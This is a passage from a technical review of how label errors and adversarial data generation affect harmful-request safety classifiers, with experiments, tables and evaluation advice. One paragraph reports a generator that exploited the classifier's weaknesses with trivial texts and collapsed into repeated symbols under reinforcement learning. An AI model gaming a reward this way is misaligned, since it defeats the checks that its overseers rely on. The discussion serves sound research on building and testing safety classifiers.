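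Ilin and colleagues discovered this when they read the generated texts, after neither approach had given the gains they expected. They don't mention checking the labels before training the classifier on these texts. The cycle added new label errors to the cleaned data it started with, and the paper doesn't say how many of the 10,000 texts were affected.

The five "safe" texts printed as examples are less clear-cut than the explanation suggests. One asks how to manipulate people, which contradicts its label. Another asks about the causes of mass shootings for a history project, and a third asks about weaknesses in internet-connected devices for research. Most policies would allow both, and they are useful hard examples. A fourth ("Can you show me how to do it myself?") has no clear label without context. Ordinary fine-tuning also gave disappointing results, and it didn't use the reward, so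 the reward can't explain them. The shifted threshold seems a better explanation.

With less constrained forms of reinforcement learning, the generator also broke down and soon produced only repeated symbols or comments from imaginary computer code. Ilin and colleagues also found that the classifier needed at least three passes through its training data first, or the generator could exploit its weaknesses with trivial texts.

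#### How strongly the reward favours wrong labels

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, use a similar reward, and their mathematics shows how strong the incentive can be. For a fixed classifier, the ideal generator writes each text with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × p^(−1/β)

where p is the classifier's probability for the intended label and β sets how costly it is to move away from the original generator. With β = 1, a text with p = 0.02 becomes 50 times as likely relative to one that the classifier gets right with certainty. A text with p = 0.3 becomes only 3.3 times as likely.

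Suppose that 2% of the original generator's texts contradict their labels (p = 0.02), 8% are hard but correctly labelled (p = 0.3), and 90% are easy (p = 0.95). The ideal generator would then write 45% contradictory texts, 12% hard ones and 43% easy ones. Real training may not go that far, but the reward pushes the generator in this direction. Deng and colleagues prove that their generator and classifier reach a stable equilibrium, but they define the generator as always preserving the label.

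Their results were nevertheless better than Apple's. Their generator rewrites existing examples eight times each, and every rewrite keeps the original's label. In each round, they add only the rewrites that the classifier gets wrong, then retrain it from scratch. Average F1 rose from round to round, and the final classifier scored 70.1% on ToxicChat. Contradictions are probably rarer when the generator starts from a labelled text than from a bare instruction, and they also mention filtering and having a model judge its own output. But the clearest gains were in French, German and Spanish. English made up 81% of the original data and only 13% of the first round's new data, so extra text in the other languages could account for much of the improvement.

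#### Adding a quality score

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, a classifier for Chinese, tried to stop the generator from earning its reward with bad texts. The generator scores each of its texts from 1 to 5 for quality. Training then favours texts that both fool the classifier and score at least 3. The table shows F1 on their own test set, in percent:

| Classifier size | Original data | Plus untrained generator | Plus generator trained the standard way | Plus generator trained with their method |
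|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.8 | 77.4 | 72.6 | 82.7 |
| 4 billion | 79.9 | 85.5 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| 8 billion | 78.9 | 84.4 | 88.9 | 89.8 |

The untrained generator provided more than half of the total gain for the smallest classifier and about half for the other two. Training the generator on the classifier's mistakes helped the larger classifiers, but the standard training method made the smallest one worse. The adapted method, which adjusts how much training may change the generator based on how well the generator already separates good texts from bad, avoided this problem.

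These gains may be smaller on other test sets, because language models rewrote 62% of this one using similar techniques. The quality score also doesn't measure whether the label is correct, so a fluent, realistic harmful request labelled safe could fool the classifier and get a 5.

*BARRED* (2026) generates borderline examples for a custom policy and has language models debate whether each label is right. Removing the debate lowered the quality of the training data, which is direct evidence that checking labels matters for borderline texts.

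### HaloGuard 2.0: checking the mistakes first

Reviewing the classifier's mistakes before generating new examples from them can also keep wrong labels out. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) did this for a classifier that checks a chatbot's reply as it appears, so that an application can stop the reply once it turns harmful. Because this classifier judges replies rather than requests, its results apply to harmful-request classifiers only by analogy.

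The team checked 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of the classifier against the written policy. Of these, 66.6% were genuine mistakes by the classifier, 19.4% were wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% were policy disagreements. The shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes.

Lenin and colleagues discarded that third and sorted the genuine mistakes into types, such as innocent uses of alarming words ("kill the lights") and replies that begin with a refusal and then help anyway. They turned each type into starting points for a generator, which produced most of the material for a set of 106,043 new replies, about half of them safe.

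#### Why the examples come in pairs

The most important type of mistake came from the original training data. In 97.8% of its harmful replies, the harm began with the first word. The classifier could therefore do well by judging only the user's request. To test for this, the team made 332 pairs, each with a safe and a harmful reply to the same request. The classifier got both replies right in only 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%.

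In the new data, each safe reply is paired with a harmful one that answers the same request in similar words and at similar length. The two differ only in the content that makes one of them harmful. In an earlier attempt, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding harmful counterparts. This halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the classifier learned that whole topics were safe.

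For a harmful-request classifier, a pair would be two requests, such as the earlier questions about killing a neighbour's dog with antifreeze and helping a dog that drank it. Vidgen's annotators made small edits for the same purpose. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 language models to write pairs of a risky text and a similar harmless one, then verifies the results.

#### A large gain that barely moved F1

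An early version of the paired data raised accuracy on the matched pairs from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to using different models to write the two halves of each pair. If one model writes all the safe replies and another writes all the harmful ones, a classifier can learn to identify which model wrote a reply. That could work on test pairs from the same pipeline, but it doesn't help on benchmarks that other people made. The team now requires the same model to write both halves and an independent judge to confirm both labels.

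The pairs also test only one weakness, and a classifier can overcome it while still making other mistakes. In another early round, the team fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on only the corrective data, and its benchmark score fell from 72.8% to 69.1%. The scores it gave replies were now closer together, so no single threshold separated safe from harmful replies as well as before. Retraining from scratch on the old and new data combined gave 70.7%, which was still below the original.

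The team solved this by averaging the two models' parameters. The averaged model kept most of the correction and restored the spread of the scores. The released model reached an F1 of 83.6% with one decision rule for all benchmarks, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. When the team chose the rule on half of each benchmark and tested it on the other half, F1 was 83.3%, so the choice of threshold added little to the score.

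The improvement may still be overstated because the team designed the new replies partly around mistakes on the six evaluation benchmarks. It blocked copies of benchmark examples from the training data, but a new benchmark would probably show a smaller gain.

### A full order of work

These experiments, together with the cleaning methods in earlier sections, suggest the following order for a harmful-request classifier:

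1. **Clean.** Flag suspect labels in the original data, have people read as many as possible, and correct or remove the wrong ones.
2. **Train.** Train the classifier, keeping back some real, hand-checked requests for validation.
3. **Collect errors.** Gather mistakes on examples that the classifier did not train on, but leave the final test set alone.
4. **Check the errors.** Sort them into genuine mistakes, wrong labels and policy disagreements. Correct the wrong labels and generate new examples only from the genuine mistakes.
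5. **Generate.** For each genuine mistake, have one model write harmful and safe requests that share a topic and most of their wording.
6. **Check the new labels.** Ask a different model to label each text without seeing the intended label, discard disagreements, and have people read a sample. A similarity filter can also remove unrealistic texts at this point.
7. **Retrain.** Train on the old and new data together, or average the old and new models if the new one has lost accuracy elsewhere.
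8. **Reset the threshold.** Choose it again on the real validation requests, since the new data may have shifted all the scores.

A team can then return to step 3, but should stop if AUPR on the validation requests falls, as it did on ToxicChat after Apple's second round with rewards.

The table shows which steps each automated project combined:

| Step | Ilin and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Lenin and colleagues |
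|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Duplicates only | Vote by language models | Left out replies on which two judges disagreed |
| Train | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Collect errors | High-loss training examples | Misclassified rewrites | Misclassified rewrites | Yes |
| Check the errors | No, but dropped the top 20% by loss | No | No | Yes |
| Generate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in pairs |
| Check the new labels | None described | Some filtering | Quality score only | Independent judge |
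| Retrain | Continued training | From scratch | From scratch | Continued training, then averaging |
| Reset the threshold | None reported | None reported | None reported | Yes, on the benchmarks |

Lenin's team came closest to following the full sequence, with some version of all eight steps, but its cleaning did not compare neighbouring examples and its classifier takes replies as input. Only Apple's experiment started with a separate step to clean existing public datasets, but it skipped the intermediate checks and the final threshold. None of the four experiments cleaned the original labels with embeddings and then generated new examples from checked mistakes, so that combination remains untested.

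## When cleaning helps, and how to measure it

One way to test data cleaning is to train the same classifier on the original labels and on the cleaned ones, then compare the scores. The result can depend heavily on which test labels count as correct, because test labels contain errors too.

### Classifiers trained on Docta's labels

Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison on all eleven datasets in their audit, using two small language models, BERT and GPT-2. They tested each classifier in two ways. In the first test, each classifier faced the kind of labels it had trained on, so the one trained on cleaned labels also had cleaned test labels. The second test used only examples on which the original and cleaned labels agree. The table shows the results for BERT before and after cleaning, in percent. The scores are F1 for the comment categories and accuracy for the last four datasets, which contain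 chatbot conversations:

| Dataset | Own kind of labels | Agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 69.8 → 73.5 | 72.5 → 74.3 |
| Severe toxicity | 7.9 → 46.5 | 8.2 → 26.5 |
| Obscene | 53.2 → 50.9 | 54.4 → 55.5 |
| Sexually explicit | 50.0 → 65.7 | 55.4 → 60.0 |
| Identity attack | 49.8 → 69.3 | 55.4 → 64.8 |
| Insult | 69.8 → 71.4 | 71.9 → 73.7 |
| Threat | 34.2 → 60.8 | 37.6 → 51.0 |
| BeaverTails | 88.4 → 92.1 | 91.6 → 92.0 |
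| SafeRLHF | 86.0 → 91.4 | 90.2 → 91.3 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 49.7 → 68.8 | 48.0 → 63.2 |
| Anthropic red-team | 79.3 → 82.1 | 82.1 → 82.9 |

Cleaning appears to help more on the first test than on the second. Across the seven comment categories, the average gain in F1 is 14.8 points on the first test and 7.2 on the second. On BeaverTails, the gain in accuracy is 3.7 points on the first and 0.4 on the second.

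For obscenity, cleaning helped on one test but not on the other. One possible reason is that F1 depends on the share of test examples labelled harmful. A classifier that catches half of the harmful comments and flags 2% of the harmless ones has an F1 of 0.40 if 2% of the comments are harmful, and 0.55 if 6% are. Relabelling the test data can therefore raise or lower F1 even if the classifier doesn't change.

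#### Why the first test favours cleaning

Docta changes labels that differ from those of neighbouring examples, which makes the cleaned labels easier to predict whether or not they are more accurate. A classifier trained on the cleaned labels also learns Docta's labelling patterns, and reproducing them raises its score on the first test.

The BeaverTails scores show how large this effect can be. Docta changed 6.96% of the labels in that dataset. If it changed the same share of the test labels, the classifier trained on original labels matched the original label on only 46% of the disputed conversations, and Docta's label on the other 54%. The classifier trained on cleaned labels matched Docta's label on 93% of them. The gain of 3.7 points then has three parts:

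- 0.6 points come from changing the test labels, since the first classifier already agreed with Docta on slightly more than half of the disputed conversations.
- 2.7 points come from the second classifier agreeing with Docta more often on those conversations.
- 0.4 points come from the conversations whose labels stayed the same.

Almost three-quarters of the gain is therefore an improvement only if Docta's changes are right. If the second classifier learned right and wrong changes equally well, cleaning raised its true accuracy only if more than about 43% of the changes were right. When people checked the labels Docta flagged for toxic comments, they found that 41.5% were wrong. The share may be higher for BeaverTails, but if it were the same, cleaning would not have raised the classifier's true accuracy.

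#### What agreed labels leave out

Zhu and colleagues argue that testing only on agreed labels removes the bias that the cleaning method introduces. This removes the largest part of the bias, because both classifiers are scored against the same labels. But the test leaves out every example that Docta relabelled, so it can't show whether the classifier improved on those examples.

Some bias also remains when the test set includes only examples with agreed labels. If every label in a dataset were chosen by coin flip, "harmful" would by chance outnumber "safe" in some groups of similar texts. Cleaning would change the "safe" labels in those groups to "harmful", and a classifier trained on the result would learn to flag every text there. The test examples with agreed labels in those groups would mostly be "harmful" too, because the test set would exclude the others as disputed. The classifier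 would therefore score above 50% accuracy even though the original labels were random.

The harmlessness data is close to this case, since Docta's estimate is that about half of its labels were wrong. This makes the rise from 48.0% to 63.2% on agreed labels hard to interpret. In a better test on the same data, each pair of conversations was kept together and the classifier had to pick the more harmful one. With a larger model, Llama 2, cleaning raised accuracy from 63.7% to 70.3% when each classifier was tested on the kind of labels it was trained on, and from 70.2% to 72.2% on agreed labels.

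#### What the human-relabelled sample adds

For toxicity, Zhu and colleagues also tested the classifiers on labels from outside Docta. In one test, ChatGPT settled every disagreement between the original and cleaned labels. F1 rose from 65.7% to 73.3% for BERT and from 61.4% to 71.4% for GPT-2. In the other test, people settled the disagreements in a sample of 2,000 comments. F1 rose from 47.3% to 53.9% for BERT and from 41.3% to 55.2% for GPT-2.

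The human-labelled sample is the strongest evidence for Docta, because its labellers did not rely on neighbouring comments. But the size of the gain does not carry over to ordinary comments, because disputed comments are about ten times as common in this sample as in the full dataset. Annotators also seem to have relabelled only the disputed comments for this test, so the errors Docta missed remain.

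Surprisingly, the classifiers improved even though people rejected most of Docta's changes. The classifiers may have learned the changes that followed a pattern and ignored many of the others. Or cleaning may have made them flag more comments, which can raise F1 if they had been flagging too few. Precision and recall would help distinguish these explanations, but the results include only F1.

### Apple's results with loss-based cleaning

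Ilin and colleagues removed the group of training examples with the highest loss and retrained their classifier. They left the test labels alone, which avoids the main problem with Docta's first test:

| Test set | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation data | 0.632 → 0.648 | 0.702 → 0.694 |
| ToxicChat | 0.492 → 0.589 | 0.442 → 0.434 |
| HarmBench | 0.846 → 0.988 | 1 → 1 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.829 → 0.867 | 0.899 → 0.931 |

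WildGuardMix is the only test set where cleaning clearly improved both F1 and the ranking of messages. On ToxicChat, F1 rose by almost 0.10 but the ranking got slightly worse, so the F1 gain probably came from a better balance between false alarms and missed requests at the default threshold.

Moving the threshold alone can produce a gain of this size. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a small classifier on ToxicChat. It found 89.5% of the harmful requests with a precision of 54.1%, for an F1 of 0.67. Choosing a new threshold on separate development data raised F1 to 0.75 without changing the labels or the classifier.

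#### Why HarmBench says little

Apple's version of HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so AUPR is 1 for any classifier, including one that scores prompts at random.

F1 varies only with recall, which rose from 73% to 98%. A classifier that flagged every message would get a perfect score, so the increase could be a real improvement, or the classifier might just be flagging more messages of every kind.

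*GLiGuard* illustrates this problem. The system has an optional rule that can only change verdicts from safe to unsafe. The rule raised F1 on HarmBench from 95.8% to 99.0% but lowered it from 73.0% to 69.0% on OpenAI's moderation data, which includes safe messages.

Ilin and colleagues also compare their AUPR of 1 with an earlier result of 0.90 on HarmBench. A score of 0.90 is impossible on a test set with no safe prompts, so the earlier result must come from a different version of the data.

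#### A weak starting point

Apple's classifier was unusually poor before cleaning. It scored 0.49 on ToxicChat, while Lin and colleagues got 0.72 in 2023 from roberta-base, a smaller model, with the original labels. The comparison isn't exact, because Ilin and colleagues do not say which version or part of the test data they used, but a different subset alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.23. Roberta-base scored about the same as Apple's classifier (0.477) after training on a different dataset, RealToxicPrompts, without any ToxicChat data.

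Training settings also mattered more than cleaning. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the same model scored only 0.23 on ToxicChat, even though the team trained it for 20 passes through the data and kept the best version. The cleaning experiment reportedly used the same setup but stopped after three passes, and the model scored 0.49 before cleaning. That difference is almost three times the gain from cleaning.

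On WildGuardMix, cleaning raised the classifier's score to 0.867, about the level that others reach without it. Islam and Surdeanu trained an ordinary 86-million-parameter classifier on the original labels, and it scored 0.872.

In Apple's later experiments, a cleaned mixture of three datasets gave better scores on ToxicChat. But Apple reports no result for the same mixture without cleaning, so the improvement may come from the additional data. On WildGuardMix, the cleaned mixture had a slightly lower F1 than the original data.

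### Where classifiers stand on ToxicChat

Islam and Surdeanu compare recent classifiers on ToxicChat version 0124. Their own system, LEG, predicts whether a request is unsafe and marks the words responsible. DeBERTa is the same kind of encoder without the explanations. The table gives F1 in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs where they report one:

| Classifier | Parameters | Trained on | F1 |
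|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat-T5-Large | 770 million | ToxicChat | 82.2 |
| LEG, large | 304 million | ToxicChat | 78.6 ± 1.2 |
| DeBERTa, base | 86 million | ToxicChat | 76.6 ± 1.0 |
| GuardReasoner | 8 billion | Several datasets, including ToxicChat | 74.8 |
| DeBERTa, large | 304 million | ToxicChat | 74.5 ± 1.2 |
| LEG, large | 304 million | AEGIS 2.0 | 70.0 ± 1.5 |
| LEG, large | 304 million | WildGuardMix | 61.7 ± 3.1 |
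| OpenAI moderation service (2024) | Not public | Not public | 61.4 |
| DeBERTa, base | 86 million | WildGuardMix | 57.9 ± 0.8 |

Large general-purpose safety models do not necessarily perform better. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* reports an F1 of 0.65 for the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.3. The model ranks requests well, with an AUC of 0.94, so a different threshold might raise its F1 considerably.

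Training on real ToxicChat requests makes the biggest difference. The small DeBERTa classifier gained almost 19 points when it trained on ToxicChat instead of WildGuardMix, about twice the gain from Apple's loss-based cleaning. Apple's best result, 0.77 from similarity filtering, is about the same as the small classifier's score, even though that classifier trained on the original labels with no filtering. A team with a poor score on ToxicChat should therefore check its training data and settings before looking for wrong labels.

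### How errors in the test labels change the score

The usual ToxicChat test has 362 harmful requests and 2,491 safe ones. Suppose a classifier flags 362 requests, 290 of them correctly. It raises 72 false alarms and misses 72 harmful requests, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80.

Now suppose that 36 of the 72 false alarms are really harmful requests that annotators mislabelled as safe. With the right labels, there are 398 harmful requests, and the classifier found 326 of them. Precision is 326/362 = 0.90, recall is 326/398 = 0.82, and F1 is 0.86. Correcting 1.3% of the test labels raises F1 by 6 points. A perfect classifier would have had an F1 of only 0.95 on the original labels.

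Checking only the classifier's apparent mistakes can exaggerate its score. There might be another 36 harmful requests that both the annotators and the classifier marked as safe, and these would not appear among the apparent mistakes. If all 72 label errors were corrected, there would be 434 harmful requests, and F1 would be 0.82 instead of 0.86.

Test errors can also reverse the order of two classifiers. Suppose that a second classifier trained on data with the same mistakes as the test labels, and learned never to flag requests like the first 36. It flags 344 requests, 284 of them correctly:

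| | F1 on recorded labels | F1 with 36 labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.801 | 0.858 |
| Second classifier | 0.805 | 0.765 |

The second classifier looks slightly better on the recorded labels but is much worse in reality. Original test labels favour a classifier that has learned the annotators' mistakes, so Apple's results on ToxicChat could understate the benefit of cleaning, although nobody has measured by how much. Docta's first test had the opposite problem, because automatically cleaned test labels favour a classifier that has learned the cleaning method's mistakes.

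### Where the evidence favours cleaning

Cleaning helped most where the original classifier did badly. On agreed labels, BERT gained between 4.5 and 18.3 points on severe toxicity, threats, identity attacks, sexually explicit comments and the harmlessness data, all of which started below 60%. It gained less than 2 points on each of the five datasets that started above 70%. On toxicity, GPT-2 started lower than BERT, at 68.1%, and gained more, 5.7 points. Obscenity is an exception, since it started low but gained little.

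This pattern has two possible explanations. Wrong labels may do the most damage in rare categories, where there are few correct examples to outweigh them. Or cleaning may have helped by making BERT flag more comments, since classifiers for rare categories tend to flag too little at the default threshold. BERT's F1 of 8% on severe toxicity suggests that it found hardly any of those comments, so almost any change that made it flag more would have raised F1. AUPR would help distinguish the two explanations, but Zhu and colleagues do not report it.

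Where the original labels are good enough to train a strong classifier, cleaning may make no measurable difference. GPT-2's accuracy on the red-team data went from 84.31% to 84.42% on agreed labels, even though Docta had changed more than 12% of that dataset. This gain and the 0.4-point gain on BeaverTails were reported without any measure of variation between training runs, so chance could explain both. In the TaeBench experiment, which compared training sets of equal size, filtering also made little difference to one of the two detectors.

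Such results may be more common than the literature suggests, because most tests come from papers that propose a cleaning method. Goswami and colleagues counted more than 50 papers on label errors, which together used over 40 datasets and at least 47 types of classifier. Fewer than 15 of the papers used text. With so many combinations of dataset and classifier, researchers can easily end up reporting one that suits their method.

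The case for cleaning is therefore strongest when the original labels are bad enough to hurt the classifier, people have confirmed that most of the changes are right, and the ranking of messages improves as well as F1. No experiment described so far meets all three conditions. Apple's cleaning of WildGuardMix improved both the ranking and F1, but nobody checked the removed labels. People did check Docta's changes to toxicity labels, but they rejected most of them. There is no good evidence yet that cleaning ToxicChat's own labels improves the ranking.

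### What a fair comparison needs

#### An untouched test set that people have checked

The team should hold out the test set before cleaning starts. The cleaning method should not change the test labels or use test messages as neighbours. At least two people should then label each test message under the written policy, without seeing the recorded label or any classifier's prediction.

If that is too much work, a team comparing two classifiers can start by labeling the messages on which they disagree. On the other messages, both classifiers are right or both are wrong, so those messages do not affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the classifiers disagree on 150 of the 2,853 ToxicChat test requests, and people side with the cleaned classifier on 90 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. Measuring F1 also requires an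 estimate of how many harmful requests there are overall, so people need to label a random sample of the remaining messages.

#### The right controls

If cleaning removes 1,000 examples, the team should also train a model on the original data with 1,000 random examples removed, in the same mix of safe and harmful labels. Comparing the two models shows whether the choice of examples mattered. If people correct the labels instead, the fairest comparison is to have them use the same amount of time to label new requests, because an hour of labelling fresh messages from real users might help more than an hour of checking suspect labels.

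To find out whether cleaning makes adversarial training work better, a team needs at least four versions of the classifier. The scores here are invented:

| | Original labels | Cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Cleaning alone adds 0.03 to the score, and adversarial training alone adds 0.04. If the two effects were independent, the combination would score 0.77. It scores 0.80, which suggests that each makes the other more effective. None of the experiments that generated new examples from a classifier's mistakes included all four versions (neither method, each method alone, and both together).

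The team also has to decide where the adversarial examples come from. Giving both classifiers the same examples isolates the effect of the original labels. Generating a separate set from each classifier's own mistakes is more realistic, but the two sets may differ in difficulty or in how many labels are wrong. Either way, both classifiers should get the same number of examples, and the test should include attacks from a source that neither trained on.

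#### Several training runs

Training the same classifier twice gives slightly different results because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. In the roberta-base experiment by Lin and colleagues, F1 had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across five runs. With that much variation, a 3-point gap between two versions could easily be chance if each was run once. With five runs of each, a gap of about 1.8 points would be fairly convincing. An interaction like the one in the table takes more data to detect because it combines the uncertainty of four scores. With five runs of each version, it would have to be larger than about 2.3 points to be as convincing.

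More runs do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the test set. With 362 harmful requests, an F1 of 0.80 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.83. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of ten content moderation models, estimates this kind of uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test messages at random with replacement and recalculating the score 2,000 times. When comparing two classifiers, it is best to use the same redrawn messages for both, since some messages are hard for both.

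#### Thresholds from separate data

Each classifier should get its own threshold, chosen on validation messages that are in neither the training set nor the test set. Otherwise, a comparison between cleaned and original labels may only show which classifier suits the default threshold. The validation labels need checking too, because any mistakes left by the original annotators will bias the threshold towards reproducing them.

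The team should report AUPR, the false positive rate and the false negative rate alongside F1. Hu found that one general-purpose model flagged 85% of benign content, while another missed 54% of harmful content. Accuracy and F1 alone do not show which of these errors a model tends to make.

The test set should also have a realistic share of harmful messages. Hu used about equal numbers of harmful and benign items, and one model, gpt-5.4-mini, flagged 9.7% of the benign ones and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones. Those error rates give an F1 for harmful content of about 0.85 on a balanced test. On ToxicChat's 362 harmful and 2,491 safe requests, they would give about 0.65, because there would be almost as many false alarms as correct detections.

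Whether a change in these error rates is an improvement depends on what each mistake costs. Hu uses a simple formula:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of messages that are harmful, and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Suppose π is 7%, and cleaning raises the false-alarm rate from 3% to 8% but cuts the miss rate from 40% to 25%. The weighted error then falls from 0.31 to 0.25 if λ is 10, but rises from 0.06 to 0.09 if λ is 1. A team should therefore choose λ before it sees the results, because choosing it afterward would let the team make the classifier look better either with or without cleaning.
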